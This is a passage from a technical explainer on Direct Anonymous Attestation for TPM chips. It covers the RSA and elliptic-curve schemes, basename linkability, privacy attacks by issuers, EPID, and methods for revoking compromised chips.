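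Smyth and colleagues observe that a corrupt issuer could also prevent a cheat's signatures from being linked by supplying a new credential for each one. With DAA, users don't have to trust a central party to protect their privacy, but verifiers still have to trust the issuer to admit only genuine chips.

In the original scheme, moving work to the host still leaves the TPM, a very cheap chip, with a heavy calculation. The TPM never handles A or e, but it has to compute S^r_v modulo a 2,048-bit number, where r_v is more than 2,700 bits long.

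### Signing a key or a message

A TPM can use DAA to sign either the public key of an AIK it has generated or a message supplied by the host. In the first case, the DAA signature replaces the certificate from a Privacy CA, and the AIK signs the PCR values as before.

When the TPM uses DAA to sign an AIK, it does the slow DAA calculation only once per AIK. But attestations signed with the same AIK remain linkable, as they are with a Privacy CA. A user who wants to avoid this needs a new AIK and a new DAA signature for each attestation, but no longer has to ask an outside party for permission.

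The TPM includes a bit in the hash to show whether it is signing an AIK or a message from the host. Without this bit, a host could generate a key in software, have the TPM sign it as a message, and present it as an AIK from inside the chip. The verifier would then accept any PCR values the host signed with that key.

The issuer can sign other values along with f, such as an expiry date or the services that the holder may use, and the host can reveal some of them and keep the rest hidden. The host does all the extra work, so adding these values doesn't require a new chip. Camenisch gives the example of a company that records the EKs of its new laptops in a database, along with the users' access rights. Each laptop then joins and receives a credential for the services its users may access. The credential works only with the TPM that joined, so malware can't usefully steal it.

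### Why nobody can identify the signer

DAA resembles a group signature, an older idea in which any member of a group can sign on the group's behalf, and outsiders learn only that some member has signed. In most group signature schemes, a manager holds a key that can "open" a signature and reveal who made it. Brickell and colleagues designed DAA without such a key.

The issuer has no other way to find the signer. During Join it saw the EK, U, A, e and one pseudonym. A later signature contains a disguised A′, a pseudonym with a different base, and answers masked by random numbers. To connect them, the issuer would need f, which has never left the TPM. As long as the assumptions hold and the bases differ, the issuer and all the verifiers couldn't find out which chip made a signature even by pooling their records, which would be enough under a Privacy CA. A court therefore couldn't get the signer's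 identity from the issuer.

This protection ends if someone extracts f. Anyone who has f can compute ζ^f for any signature, old or new, and check whether it matches, which reveals whether the chip made that signature.

The designers could have kept an opener and given the job to a trustworthy body, but users would then have had much the same worries about that body as about a Privacy CA. Without an opener, however, no one can trace an individual suspicious signature to its signer. An inspector who received a DAA signature showing that an AI chip had run forbidden software would know that some certified chip had broken the rules, but could not use the signature to find it.

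### The elliptic-curve form in TPM 2.0

TPM 2.0 replaced the RSA calculations with calculations on elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for combining two points into a third. Combining x copies of a point P gives P^x, and finding x from P and P^x is again a discrete logarithm problem. Schnorr's protocol works the same way on these points as it does modulo 23.

The credential also requires a pairing, a function that takes one point from each of two groups and produces a value in a third. The groups have fixed starting points, and P₂ is the one for the second group. Its useful property is that exponents can move outside:

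pair(P^x, Q^y) = pair(P, Q)^(x·y)

This lets a verifier check how two points relate to each other without knowing the secret exponents involved.

In the FIDO Alliance's version, the issuer has two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes X = P₂^x and Y = P₂^y. Join produces a credential of four points, A, B, C and D, which have nothing to do with the A of the RSA scheme:

1. The issuer sends a random number, from which both sides compute the point B with a hash function.
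2. The TPM picks its secret f, returns D = B^f and proves with Schnorr's protocol that it knows f.
3. The issuer checks the EK certificate and computes A = B^(1/y) and C = (A·D)^x.
4. The issuer encrypts the credential so that only the TPM with this EK and this DAA key can unlock it. The host does so with TPM2_ActivateCredential, the same command that it would use with a Privacy CA.

To sign, the host picks a random number k and raises all four points to the power k to get A′, B′, C′ and D′. The new points satisfy the same relations, so they still form a valid credential for f, but they look unrelated to the original points. The TPM then only has to prove that it knows the f for which D′ = B′^f.

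The TPM does its part of the proof in two commands. In the first, TPM2_Commit, the host gives the TPM the point B′. The TPM picks a random r, stores it and returns B′^r. The host and the TPM use this value and the message to compute the challenge c. The second is a signing command such as TPM2_Sign, which returns s = r + c·f. This is the same calculation as in the toy example, except that it uses an elliptic curve. If the verifier wants a pseudonym, TPM2_Commit can also apply f and r to a point calculated from the basename, so that the same s works for both points.

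The verifier checks the TPM's proof and two pairing equations:

pair(A′, Y) = pair(B′, P₂)

pair(C′, P₂) = pair(A′·D′, X)

The first equation shows that A′ and B′ differ by the secret exponent y, and the second shows that C′ contains the secret exponent x. Only the issuer could have produced points that satisfy both. This rests on the LRSW assumption (named after Lysyanskaya, Rivest, Sahai and Wolf) that even someone who has seen many such credentials cannot make one for a new secret.

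In this design, the chip performs one simple proof, and the host extends it to whichever scheme it needs. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues call the idea "rather beautiful", although they found serious errors in the original commands. TPM 1.2 supported only the RSA scheme. TPM 2.0 also supports a second family of credentials, based on a different assumption, q-SDH. *Anonymous Attestation Using the Strong Diffie Hellman Assumption Revisited* (Camenisch, Drijvers and Lehmann, 2016) gives a version with a full security proof.

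The elliptic-curve form is smaller because the best known attacks on elliptic curves are much slower than the best methods for factoring large numbers, so shorter numbers give similar protection. With the parameters that Camenisch suggests, an RSA signature is about 1.2 kilobytes. The FIDO Alliance's signature on a 256-bit curve is 356 bytes, and a pseudonym would add another 65. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because the FIDO Alliance now advises against the TPM standard's 256-bit curve, which researchers have found to be weaker than they had thought. On the standard's 638-bit curve, the same signature would be 884 bytes, still shorter than the RSA version.

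Moving DAA from RSA to pairings mainly sped up the work on the chip. Lehmann (2016), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation & TPM2.0*, describes the RSA version as "very slow", and its slowest part was the work that the designers could not move off the chip. Brickell, Chen and Li (2008), who moved DAA to pairings in *Simplified Security Notions of Direct Anonymous Attestation*, claimed much shorter keys and signatures than in the RSA scheme but a similar amount of computation. Pairings take a lot of computation, so the total need not fall by much, but the TPM never computes them. The host computes pairings once, when it checks its new credential, and the verifier computes them for each signature. Without a pseudonym, the TPM computes only one power of a point and a short sum for each proof, using numbers of 256 bits instead of thousands.

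## When two signatures can be linked

In the original DAA scheme, every signature contains a pseudonym, N = ζ^f modulo Γ. The chip uses the same secret f each time, so the base ζ determines whether two of its signatures can be linked.

If the host picks a fresh random ζ for each signature, the chip is anonymous. N is different each time, and nobody without f can link the values as long as the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption holds. In the elliptic-curve form, the host can get the same result by omitting the pseudonym.

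If the host calculates ζ from a basename, the chip is pseudonymous. The same basename always gives the same ζ, so a chip always produces the same N for that basename. For any other basename, it produces an N that looks unrelated.

### Two chips and two verifiers

In the toy example modulo 23, suppose that a bank's basename gives ζ = 4 and a newspaper's gives ζ = 9. Chip A has the secret f = 7 and chip B has f = 5. Their pseudonyms are:

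| | Bank (ζ = 4) | Newspaper (ζ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A (f = 7) | 8 | 4 |
| Chip B (f = 5) | 12 | 8 |

If the bank sees 8 twice, it knows that the same chip has come back. It also knows that 8 and 12 come from different chips, so it can count its visitors without knowing who they are. But if the bank and the newspaper compare their lists, the only number they have in common is 8, which came from chip A at the bank and chip B at the newspaper, so they can't match the lists by eye.

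The bank and the newspaper could match their pseudonyms if they knew how their two bases were related. Here the newspaper's base is the bank's base raised to the power 8 (9 = 4^8 modulo 23), so raising the bank's pseudonyms to the same power gives the newspaper's: 8^8 = 4 and 12^8 = 8. To prevent colluding verifiers from choosing bases with a known relation, the host has to calculate ζ by hashing the basename and not accept a number from the verifier. The verifiers can still choose the basenames, but they can't control the resulting bases. Finding the relation afterwards means computing a discrete logarithm, which nobody can do for numbers of the size that DAA uses without a large quantum computer.

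The bank's count is exact only if each chip has a single secret. A TPM calculates its secret, f, by hashing a built-in seed with the issuer's long-term public key and a counter. If the host changes the counter, the chip gets a new f, but it then needs another credential, which the issuer can refuse.

Because f depends on the issuer's key, a chip with credentials from two issuers has two unrelated secrets, and a shared basename does not link its signatures under one to those under the other. But if one issuer runs several groups of chips under the same long-term key, a chip has the same f in every group it joins. For users who don't want verifiers to link them across groups, Smyth and colleagues suggest including the group's own public key when calculating ζ, but this makes it easier for a misbehaving chip to start afresh in another group.

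### Who chooses the basename

The host and the verifier agree on the basename. The host gives ζ to the TPM, so the host can refuse a basename, and the verifier can reject any signature that doesn't use the one it asked for. Researchers call this "user-controlled linkability", which slightly overstates the user's control, because if a bank insists on a permanent basename, the user can only accept it or go to another bank.

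To make even this choice, the user has to know who else uses the name. If a bank and an insurer both ask for the basename "customer-check", they can link a chip's visits to both. The DAA protocol does not specify how to construct basenames, and Ben Smyth, Mark Ryan and Chen pointed out in 2007 that a host could therefore allow such links by accident. They considered it infeasible for most ordinary users to have the host keep a list of every name it has used and with whom. They also rejected a worldwide registry of names, because it would bring back the kind of central bottleneck that DAA was meant to remove.

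The proposed solution is to put information that the host can check into the basename, such as the verifier's public key, the web address of the service, the type of signature, and start and expiry dates. The host asks the verifier to prove its identity and checks that identity against the basename. The host then needs to remember only the basenames it never wants to use again.

### Changing the basename at intervals

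A date in the basename limits how long a verifier can follow a chip. If the bank adds the day's date, it can link all of a chip's visits on 7 October, but on 8 October the same chip has a new pseudonym. When the basename changes very often, the chip is almost anonymous. If the basename never changes, the verifier can link the chip's signatures for as long as the credential lasts.

A long history of linked records is a risk even without a name attached. *Preventing Attacks on Anonymous Data Collection* (Catarineu, Claßen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a home address, a work address and a kindergarten address. Each reveals little on its own, but someone who knows that all three belong to one person may be able to identify that person. With daily basenames, the identification would expose only one day of the person's records.

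If a verifier can't link signatures, it also can't detect rogue TPMs and other misbehaving chips by counting how often a pseudonym appears. Catarineu and colleagues found a way to link only the users who exceed a limit. Their system collected data for the search engine Cliqz from a few million users, with DAA running in ordinary software instead of TPMs. Suppose each user may send five search queries a day. The basename consists of the name of the service, the date and a number from 0 to 4, and the user's software uses each number once a day. The five messages have different basenames, so the collector can't link them. To send a sixth, the user has to repeat a basename, and therefore a pseudonym, and the collector discards the message.

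The software uses the five numbers in random order. If it always counted upwards, a message with the number 4 would show that its sender had already sent four others that day.

### An issuer that gives each chip its own key

*Covert Identity Information in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Rudolph, 2007) showed that an issuer could identify chips by using a different key for each one.

*On a Possible Privacy Flaw in Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)* (Leung, Chen and Mitchell, 2007) explains how the attack works. In the TCG's design, an outside certificate authority certifies an issuer's long-term key. The issuer uses that key to certify its own shorter-term keys, which it uses to produce credentials. Each TPM calculates its secret, f, from the long-term key, so the issuer can replace a shorter-term key without forcing every chip to change f. But the issuer can also create a different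 shorter-term key for each chip and record it with the chip's EK. When the chip later signs, its host sends the verifier the public key needed to check the signature. A colluding verifier can pass this key to the issuer, which looks up the EK, and the user cannot detect this.

Leung and colleagues, who include one of DAA's designers, reply that an issuer could hardly do this to everyone, because it would need as many keys as there are chips. If it published the keys in a directory, anyone could see that something was wrong, and a single honest verifier that logged issuer keys would soon notice too.

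They also argue that a verifier taking its keys from a directory would have too much work, because it would not know which key to use and might have to try 100,000 or a million for each signature. This part of the argument is weaker. Catarineu and colleagues needed 6.8 milliseconds to check an elliptic-curve DAA signature, so trying a million keys would take one processor core just under two hours. That is too slow for a login but not for an investigation. If the host sends the key itself, as Rudolph assumed, the verifier does not need to search.

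Detection is therefore the better defence, but it works only against mass surveillance. To follow one person, an issuer needs only two keys, one for the target and one for everybody else. Leung and colleagues concede that this attack is much more likely to succeed unnoticed. An honest verifier might wonder why one key had so few users, but a new key would also have few users.

They propose two main remedies. An outside authority could certify the shorter-term keys as well, although users would then have to trust it not to certify too many. Or an auditor could count how many chips have credentials from each key, so that users would know whether they shared a key with a thousand other chips or with only three, in which case they should be careful. To avoid counting a chip twice, the auditor would ask for its EK, an identifier that users want to keep private. The chip could send a DAA signature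 instead, but then a dishonest issuer could inflate the count with chips that existed only in software.

Catarineu and colleagues take a simpler approach. Their clients download the issuer's list of public keys anonymously, so the issuer can't single out a particular user. The clients download the list again from time to time and can stop sending data if a key has changed before its expiry date.

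### An issuer and a verifier that use the same name

The attack that Smyth, Ryan and Chen published in 2007 needs no special keys. When a chip joins, it gives the issuer a pseudonym based on the issuer's basename. In the original scheme, the host turned issuers' and verifiers' basenames into bases in the same way, so a verifier that used the issuer's basename received the pseudonym the issuer already had on file.

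Suppose the issuer's basename gives ζ = 4. When chip A joins, the issuer records the chip's EK next to its pseudonym, 8. Later, a verifier using the same basename receives a signature containing 8. The verifier asks the issuer which chip has that pseudonym, and the issuer can identify chip A.

This can happen without the issuer and verifier conspiring. An online service might issue credentials when customers register and check signatures when they log in, and it would be natural to use the same basename for both. The protocol did not forbid this. Smyth and colleagues later added that an eavesdropper could carry out the attack alone if the issuer and verifier shared a basename and the chip sent its EK unencrypted when it joined. The security proof by Brickell and colleagues had not revealed the problem.

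The solution is to put a 0 in front of the basename when a chip joins and a 1 when it signs:

ζ for joining = hash(0, basename)

ζ for signing = hash(1, basename)

The bases now differ even if the names are the same. The host does this calculation, so the fix needs only new software, not new TPMs.

In 2015 Smyth and colleagues checked the repair with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol and can sometimes prove that there are none. They gave the attacker control of the issuer and let it ask two honest chips to join and sign any number of times. One of the two chips then signed a message, either with a random base or with a basename that neither had used before. The scheme counted as private if the attacker could not tell which chip had signed. ProVerif found an attack on the original scheme in 39 seconds and took 26 seconds to prove that the corrected one was private.

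This proof assumes that the encryption and hash functions are perfect and that the host and the TPM are both honest. It also assumes that both chips use the same issuer key, so it does not cover Rudolph's attack. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

A device's reaction to a message can also reveal which device it is. Hirschi, Baelde and Delaune (2017), in *A method for unbounded verification of privacy-type properties*, describe an attacker who records a message meant for one radio tag and sends it to a tag that may be the same one. If a badly designed tag continues the protocol only when the message was meant for it, the attacker learns whether the tags are the same. Hirschi and colleagues developed an automated way to check for leaks of this kind as well as leaks in the messages themselves, and applied it to DAA, among other protocols.

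### A TPM built to leak

All of these defences fail if the manufacturer built the TPM to replace the random number in each signature with the chip's serial number, encrypted. In the RSA scheme, the random number is 80 bits long. Thirty bits are enough to give a billion chips separate serial numbers, and the other 50 could hold a counter so the encrypted result never repeats. The chip could leak its 208-bit secret f in the same way over three signatures, and the manufacturer could then sign as that chip.

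Users have more control over the host than over the TPM, because they can run open-source software on hardware from a different manufacturer. This is the reason for giving the host a larger part in signing.

In one solution, the TPM and the host each contribute half of the randomness. The TPM first commits to its number by sending the host a hash of it. The host replies with its own number, and the signature uses a combination of the two. The TPM can no longer choose the result, but it can still refuse to sign some results. For example, it could sign only when the final hash begins with a certain pattern. With a ten-bit pattern, it would refuse about a thousand requests for every one it signed, which the host would surely detect. A pattern of one or two bits would be much harder to detect but would also reveal much less.

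A more thorough solution is to split the secret itself between the TPM and the host. Suppose the TPM's share is 7 and the host's is 3. For the base 4, the TPM calculates 4^7 = 8 (modulo 23), and the host raises this to the power 3 to get the pseudonym 6. In the full scheme, the TPM's answer has only one correct value, which the host can check, so the TPM can't hide a serial number in it. The host also produces the zero-knowledge proof about the credential, without the TPM's help. The TPM does less work than in earlier schemes, while the host and the verifier do more. Signing or verifying takes an estimated time of under 40 milliseconds. But this solution would require significant changes to the TPM standard, whereas sharing the randomness would need only small ones.

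### Clues outside the signature

A verifier may be able to link signatures without looking at N, even if the chips and issuers are honest. The easiest way is through a reused AIK, which links attestations even if the DAA signature that certified it used a random ζ.

Network addresses are just as revealing. A chip must identify itself to the issuer when it joins, so if its host contacts a verifier from the same address a minute later, the issuer and the verifier can easily match the two contacts. Catarineu and colleagues' software sends its messages through Tor, a network of relays run by many organisations that hides where traffic comes from. It also pads every signed message to the same size, about 16 kilobytes, and waits a random time between operations so that nobody can match them by timing. 95 per cent of messages took no more than 0.23 seconds without Tor and 3.25 seconds with it. The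 delay hardly matters for collecting data in the background but would annoy someone waiting to log in.

Software measurements are harder to hide, because they are the reason for the attestation. An unusual combination of software versions can be as distinctive as a serial number. Twenty independent yes-or-no differences, each dividing the machines in half, can single out one computer among a million. The IETF's *DAA for RATS* (2022), a draft standard for using DAA in remote attestation on the internet, says that personal information can cause problems in both the evidence a device sends and the verdict on it. A verifier that needs to know only whether the software is on an approved list could have another party read the log and report yes or no, but that party would then see the measurements instead.

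These clues matter more when the anonymity set is small to begin with. Suppose an issuer has given credentials to 10,000 chips. If 200 run the same software as the signer, and three of those are in the signer's city, the signer is one of three. A lasting basename also lets the verifier link different visits by the same chip and combine the clues from them.

An issuer may have few chips because it is new or specialised, or because it deliberately keeps the number low. Catarineu and colleagues point out that a dishonest issuer could turn away everyone except the person it wanted to watch. The target's host would join normally and see nothing wrong. Cryptography cannot prevent this, but the collector would lose the data of all its other users, some of whom would probably complain publicly that they could not join.

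## How a compromised chip is revoked

To revoke a rogue TPM, someone has to notice that its keys have been stolen, work out which keys are affected and get verifiers to reject whatever those keys sign. A Privacy CA can do most of this itself, while DAA leaves much more of it to the verifiers.

### Striking an EK from the Privacy CA's list

If a stolen private EK turns up, say on a website, the Privacy CA can compute the matching public key and remove it from its list of valid chips. Camenisch adds that the CA can refuse requests that use the same EK too often, since many machines may be sharing it. He leaves the limit to each CA's risk policy.

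Both measures stop only new certificates. Suppose a thief uses a stolen EK to obtain 50 AIK certificates, each valid for a year, before the CA stops accepting the EK. The verifiers never see the EK, so the thief can keep using the certificates until they expire. To cancel them sooner, the CA needs its record of which EK was used to obtain each certificate.

The CA can also use this record to trace an AIK back to its EK. If a verifier finds that an AIK has signed false measurements and reports it, the CA can look up the EK and revoke all the chip's other AIKs, even if nobody has found the private key. But a court, or a verifier colluding with the CA, could use the same lookup to identify an honest user, which is the main risk to privacy. Deleting the record would remove that risk, but the CA could then no longer find the chip's other AIKs to revoke them.

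If certificates last only a week, the CA can delete each record after a week, which leaves much less for an attacker to steal. Revoking certificates can also weaken privacy, because if 50 AIKs appear on the public list on the same morning, verifiers can guess that they belonged to one chip.

Counting requests can also miss abuse, because the CA sees how often a chip requests certificates but not how often they are used. A thief who has the private EK can get a certificate for one AIK made in software, copy that AIK to a thousand computers and never contact the CA again.

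### Listing stolen secrets

With DAA, verifiers can reject a stolen key without asking anyone. A verifier with a list of stolen secrets raises the signature's base ζ to each secret f on the list and rejects the signature if any result equals the pseudonym N. In the toy example modulo 23, if f = 7 is on the list and the signature uses ζ = 4, the verifier computes 4^7 = 8 and rejects the pseudonym 8. Choosing random bases does not help the thief. If the thief switches to ζ = 16, the verifier computes 16^7 = 18 and rejects the pseudonym 18. In the elliptic-curve form, a signature without a pseudonym still contains the points B′ and D′, so the verifier can check whether D′ = B′^f for each f on the list.

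For this check, the verifier computes one exponentiation for each secret on the list, and the chip does no extra work. Camenisch expected the list to be short. He also noted that the exponents are only about 200 bits long and that a verifier can test many entries together.

No authority needs to certify the list. Anyone who discovers a stolen f along with the rest of its credential can publish them, and everyone else can check that the numbers satisfy the credential equation. An authority can't misuse the list to trace an intact chip, because it would have to know that chip's f.

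The issuer has to act too, or whoever holds the chip could have it generate a new f and join again. The issuer has on file the pseudonym each chip used when it joined. It can compute the same pseudonym from the stolen f, find the chip's EK and refuse that EK any new credentials, as Ge and Tate recommend.

Publishing f also lets anyone pick out the chip's old signatures. Intel's extension of DAA, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), uses the same kind of list. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010), say they intended this loss of privacy as a penalty for the revoked device. But if a thief extracted the key from someone else's laptop, the penalty falls on the laptop's owner, whose visits become linkable.

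A published key is also poor evidence, as Benoy (2011), a researcher at the US National Security Agency, explained in the talk *Direct Anonymous Attestation: Revocation and Anonymity*. Suppose that Alice's key leaks, and Eve gets it before the revocation list has reached everyone. Eve joins as a new member with Alice's key, and her signatures then link to Alice's. Because this is possible, Alice can disown anything signed after her key appeared on the list, including signatures she made. The argument assumes that new members can choose their own keys. A working TPM generates its own key, f, so Eve would also need a compromised TPM or a careless issuer.

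The list's biggest weakness is that someone has to find a stolen key before they can add it. A thief who wants to keep using the key has good reason not to publish it.

### Counting pseudonyms

If all signatures use the same basename, a verifier can detect a shared key without knowing f. Every copy of the key produces the same pseudonym, so a thousand computers using f = 7 all appear at the bank as 8. In *Unforgeable Blinded Credentials*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2006) predicted that each site would keep its own blacklist of pseudonyms that appeared suspiciously often, alongside a global blacklist of stolen keys that had been published.

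A local ban lasts only as long as the basename. Suppose the bank bans 8 and then changes its basename, so that ζ goes from 4 to 9. The stolen key now produces 4, which is not on the ban list. If the bank kept its ban on 8, it would turn away an uncompromised chip with f = 5, because 9^5 = 8. A permanent ban requires a permanent basename, which lets the bank link all of each honest customer's visits.

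Benoy notes that such a history makes it easier to decide which chips to revoke. But verifiers can't share their local bans, because a chip has a different pseudonym at each of them. So if each verifier tolerates 20 attestations a day, a thief can make 20,000 a day by spreading them over 1,000 verifiers.

In *Scrappy*, Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind for websites that uses the TPM in an ordinary laptop. It works like Catarineu and colleagues' limit on search queries, but the basename includes the current time window, which was one minute in the prototype. The website can delete its log when the window ends. The whole exchange took 0.32 seconds and used 679 bytes.

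Akama and colleagues say that the limit holds even if someone extracts the key. A thousand copies of the key still produce one pseudonym, so they share one request a minute at each website. For this to work, the issuer must give each EK only one credential.

For attestation, however, limiting requests is only a partial defence. The thief can still get one false attestation accepted every minute. The owner of the original chip shares this limit, so if the thief's request arrives first, the website rejects the owner's.

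### A stolen key that nobody notices

The hardest case is when an attacker extracts f and its credential, keeps the theft secret and uses a new random base for every signature. Because f is not on any revocation list and no pseudonym repeats, a thousand computers can share the key and produce signatures indistinguishable from those of a thousand honest chips. Brickell and Li state that DAA cannot revoke such a key. An attacker could use it to impersonate any number of devices, including AI chips.

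Other evidence may still show that a key has been stolen. If an issuer has given credentials to 10,000 chips and verifiers together receive more signatures than 10,000 chips could produce, someone must be using a stolen key. An investigator might also find altered software on a computer that has just attested that its software is unaltered. But this evidence doesn't reveal which key the thief is using.

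The issuer could then change its public key and give new credentials only to chips it has not revoked. *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2018) describes this as one of two approaches that Chen and Li reviewed for TPM 2.0. In the other, verifiers keep revocation lists. Changing the key works well if the issuer knows which chip is compromised. Otherwise, the issuer has no reason to exclude that chip, and a thief who has the chip or its EK can join again with everyone else.

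Verifiers can prevent the quiet attack by refusing random bases, which makes chips pseudonymous, at least for an hour or a day at a time. A verifier that lets chips stay fully anonymous may never notice a shared key. Camenisch treats this as a question of risk that each verifier settles in its own policy.

### Camenisch's two-stage remedy

This is why Camenisch found DAA less private than a Privacy CA in one respect. DAA left the counting to the verifier, which can't count a chip's visits without recognising the chip. Users had to choose between a verifier that always recognised them and a CA that could expose them completely if it shared its records.

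Camenisch's solution was to separate the counting from the service. The chip first shows a counting authority that it has not made too many requests. In return it gets an anonymous ticket, which he calls a frequency certificate, and it spends the ticket at the verifier later. It works like this:

1. When the chip joins, the issuer signs an extra number κ, unique to that chip, along with f. The credential equation becomes A^e·R^f·R₂^κ·S^v = Z (modulo n), where R₂ is another number in the issuer's public key.
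2. When the host wants a ticket, it sends the counting authority a DAA signature made with a permanent basename. The authority checks the pseudonym against the list of stolen secrets and counts how often it has appeared.
3. If the chip is within its limit, the authority signs a ticket without seeing what is in it. The ticket contains κ and a hash of the verifier's name and a random number chosen by the host.
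4. The host later gives the verifier the name and the random number, with a DAA signature made with a random base. It proves in zero knowledge that the ticket and the chip's credential contain the same κ.
5. The verifier checks that the ticket has its own name on it and that it has not seen the random number before.

The shared κ stops users from passing tickets to one another, and the random number stops them from using a ticket twice. The authority knows how many tickets a pseudonym has requested but not where the chip uses them. The verifier knows that the chip is within the limit but can't link this visit to earlier ones. According to Camenisch, this remains true even if the issuer, the counting authorities and all the verifiers collude. A verifier can therefore do the counting itself.

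The TPM only has to make ordinary DAA signatures, so the scheme would have worked with existing TPM 1.2 chips, though the host and the issuer need new software. The host must also wait between getting a ticket and using it, or the timing will link the two events. If tickets expire, the expiry time must be coarse, such as a day, because one accurate to the second would identify the ticket. Camenisch's paper gives only an informal argument for the scheme's security.

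Tickets also bring back some of a Privacy CA's workload, since every visit uses one up. But users no longer have to trust the authority with their privacy, which was the more serious problem. If all verifiers accept tickets from the same authority, a thief can no longer avoid detection by spreading requests among them, though one who stays within a single chip's normal allowance will still go undetected.

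### Revoking a chip by its signature

EPID is deployed in billions of chips, according to *Lattice EPID with Efficient Revocation* (Jeudy and Sanders, 2025). It handles a stolen key differently, by putting a suspect signature on a list. From then on, every chip must prove that it did not make that signature, so nobody has to know the stolen key or the chip's identity.

Brickell and Li give an example from copy protection. A server gives each genuine device its own film key, which decrypts films. A thief extracts the EPID key from one device, uses it to obtain a film key, and hides the film key in a program for copying films. He never publishes the EPID key. When investigators find the program, they extract the film key and use the server's records to find the EPID signature the thief used to get it. They can't tell which device made the signature, but they can add the signature to the revocation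 list.

An EPID signature contains a random base B and the value K = B^f, which correspond to ζ and N in DAA. Each entry on the list is a pair (B_i, K_i) from a suspect signature. For each entry, a chip that wants to sign must prove in zero knowledge that it knows an f for which

K = B^f and K_i ≠ B_i^f

The chip also proves that the issuer has signed this f, so it can't choose a different secret for the occasion.

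Brickell and Li suggest using an existing proof by Camenisch and Shoup for the second part. The chip picks a random number r and computes

C = (B_i^f / K_i)^r

If the chip made the listed signature, B_i^f and K_i are equal, so C is 1 whatever r is. Otherwise, C looks like a random number. The verifier rejects the signature if C = 1. The chip uses an extended version of Schnorr's protocol to prove that it computed C with the same f as K.

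Suppose the list contains the pair (4, 8), which came from a stolen key with f = 7. Working modulo 23, an honest chip with f = 5 computes 4^5 = 12, and then 12/8 = 13, because 8·13 leaves a remainder of 12. With r = 4, the chip gets C = 13^4 = 18, and the verifier accepts. A computer using the stolen key gets 8/8 = 1, and no choice of r can change that. Without r, the chip would send the same value for this entry every time, and verifiers could use it to link the chip's signatures.

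Publishing f lets a verifier identify the chip's past signatures by testing them against the stolen secret. Revoking the chip by listing its signatures doesn't expose its past in this way, because old signatures lack the proofs needed to check them against a new list.

The issuer still has to refuse a second credential to the same EK. Otherwise, the thief could join again with a new f and pass every test.

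### The cost of a long list

An EPID chip needs four exponentiations to sign when the signature list is empty. Each entry adds three, or two if the chip combines its proofs, so a list of 1,000 entries brings the total to 3,004 without combining. The verifier does two more exponentiations for each entry, or one if the chip combined its proofs. In Intel's implementation, each entry also makes the signature longer, because the signature contains a separate proof for every entry.

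The chip has to do all this itself, because Brickell and Li left out DAA's division of work between the chip and the host. They also left out basenames, though they say both would be easy to add back.

They considered this acceptable because they expected revocation to be rare. A chip that changes owner or is stolen with a laptop is still genuine, so it is revoked only if its key has been extracted. They assumed that extracting a key would take a physical attack on each device. If someone found a way to extract keys from thousands of chips with software alone, the list could soon become too long to use. Intel's developer documentation also provides for revoking a whole group of chips. In Intel's description, the verifier checks for group revocation first, then the two lists, then any blacklist of its own. Revoking a group greatly reduces the work but also shuts out every honest chip in it.

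Revocation is harder to make efficient in schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Jeudy and Sanders report that these schemes need either very general proofs or proofs about an amount of secret data that grows with the revocation list, which makes signatures large or slow to compute. They propose a faster design that takes most of this material out of the zero-knowledge proof.

### The power of whoever controls the list

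The list can also be used to identify honest users. Suppose a forum wants to know whether a particular bank customer wrote an anonymous, chip-signed post. If the forum can get the post's signature onto the list, the bank only has to ask the customer to attest. If the customer's chip can't produce a valid signature, it signed the post.

If a chip made exactly one of 1,000 signatures, the list's controller can find that signature in about ten attempts. The controller lists half of the signatures, sees whether the chip fails, and keeps halving the remaining candidates.

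Benoy warns of this kind of manipulation and adds that even a successful signature reveals that the chip made none of the listed signatures. He also thinks that anonymity makes the list easier to abuse. Nobody can check a chip's record to see whether it deserved to be revoked, and a rule such as "three strikes and you're out" is hard to apply when nobody can tell which chip each strike belongs to.

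In systems that combine basenames with a shared signature list, a verifier can also turn a local ban into a global one by submitting the chip's pseudonym to the list. Benoy points out that the verifier can disguise the pseudonym first. In the toy example, squaring both numbers in (4, 8) gives (16, 18), which still matches the same chip because 16^7 = 18, but no longer shows the bank's base. Brickell and Li's revocation manager checks the whole signature before listing it, which would prevent the disguise if the manager is honest.

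Brickell and Li argue that users are still better off than with an opener, who could secretly identify any signer. A user whose chip is on the list can find out that someone has revoked it or may be tracing it. But by then the verifier may have noticed that the chip can't sign, and a user who refuses to answer may look just as suspicious. If everyone gets the same numbered list, users can compare copies to see whether someone has made a special list for them.

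Brickell and Li's proof of anonymity covers only chips whose signatures are not on the list. Jeudy and Sanders prove their scheme secure in a stricter model that allows for malicious lists. Even so, no scheme can hide that a chip has failed the test, because the list exists to make certain chips fail.

The methods differ in what someone must know to use them and in what they cost honest users:

| Method | What someone must know | Who can use it | Cost to privacy | What escapes it |
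|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking an EK | The EK, or an AIK that the CA can trace to it | The Privacy CA | The CA keeps records that can identify users | AIKs already certified, if the CA has deleted its records |
| Counting certificate requests | How often each EK asks | The Privacy CA | The CA sees how often each chip asks | One certified AIK shared by many computers |
| Listing stolen secrets | The secret f | Any verifier | Anyone can link the chip's past signatures | A stolen key that nobody has found |
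| Counting pseudonyms | How often a pseudonym appears under one basename | Each verifier, for its own visitors | The verifier can link visits by honest chips | Random bases, or use spread over many verifiers |
| Frequency certificates | How often a pseudonym asks for tickets | The counting authority, which may be the verifier | The authority can link requests for tickets but not visits | A thief who stays within one chip's allowance |
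| Listing signatures (EPID) | One signature made with the stolen key | Whoever controls the list | The controller can test whether a chip made a given signature | A stolen key whose signatures nobody suspects |
| Changing the issuer's key | Which chip to exclude | The issuer | Every chip must identify itself to the issuer again | A compromised chip that the issuer can't identify |

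## Flaws and costs found in the DAA standards

The revocation methods assume that a thief can get a chip's secret f only by breaking into the chip. Acar, Nguyen and Zaverucha (2013) showed in *A TPM Diffie-Hellman Oracle* that software on the host could at least make f easier to find, using only the ordinary commands in the draft of TPM 2.0.

### The Diffie-Hellman oracle

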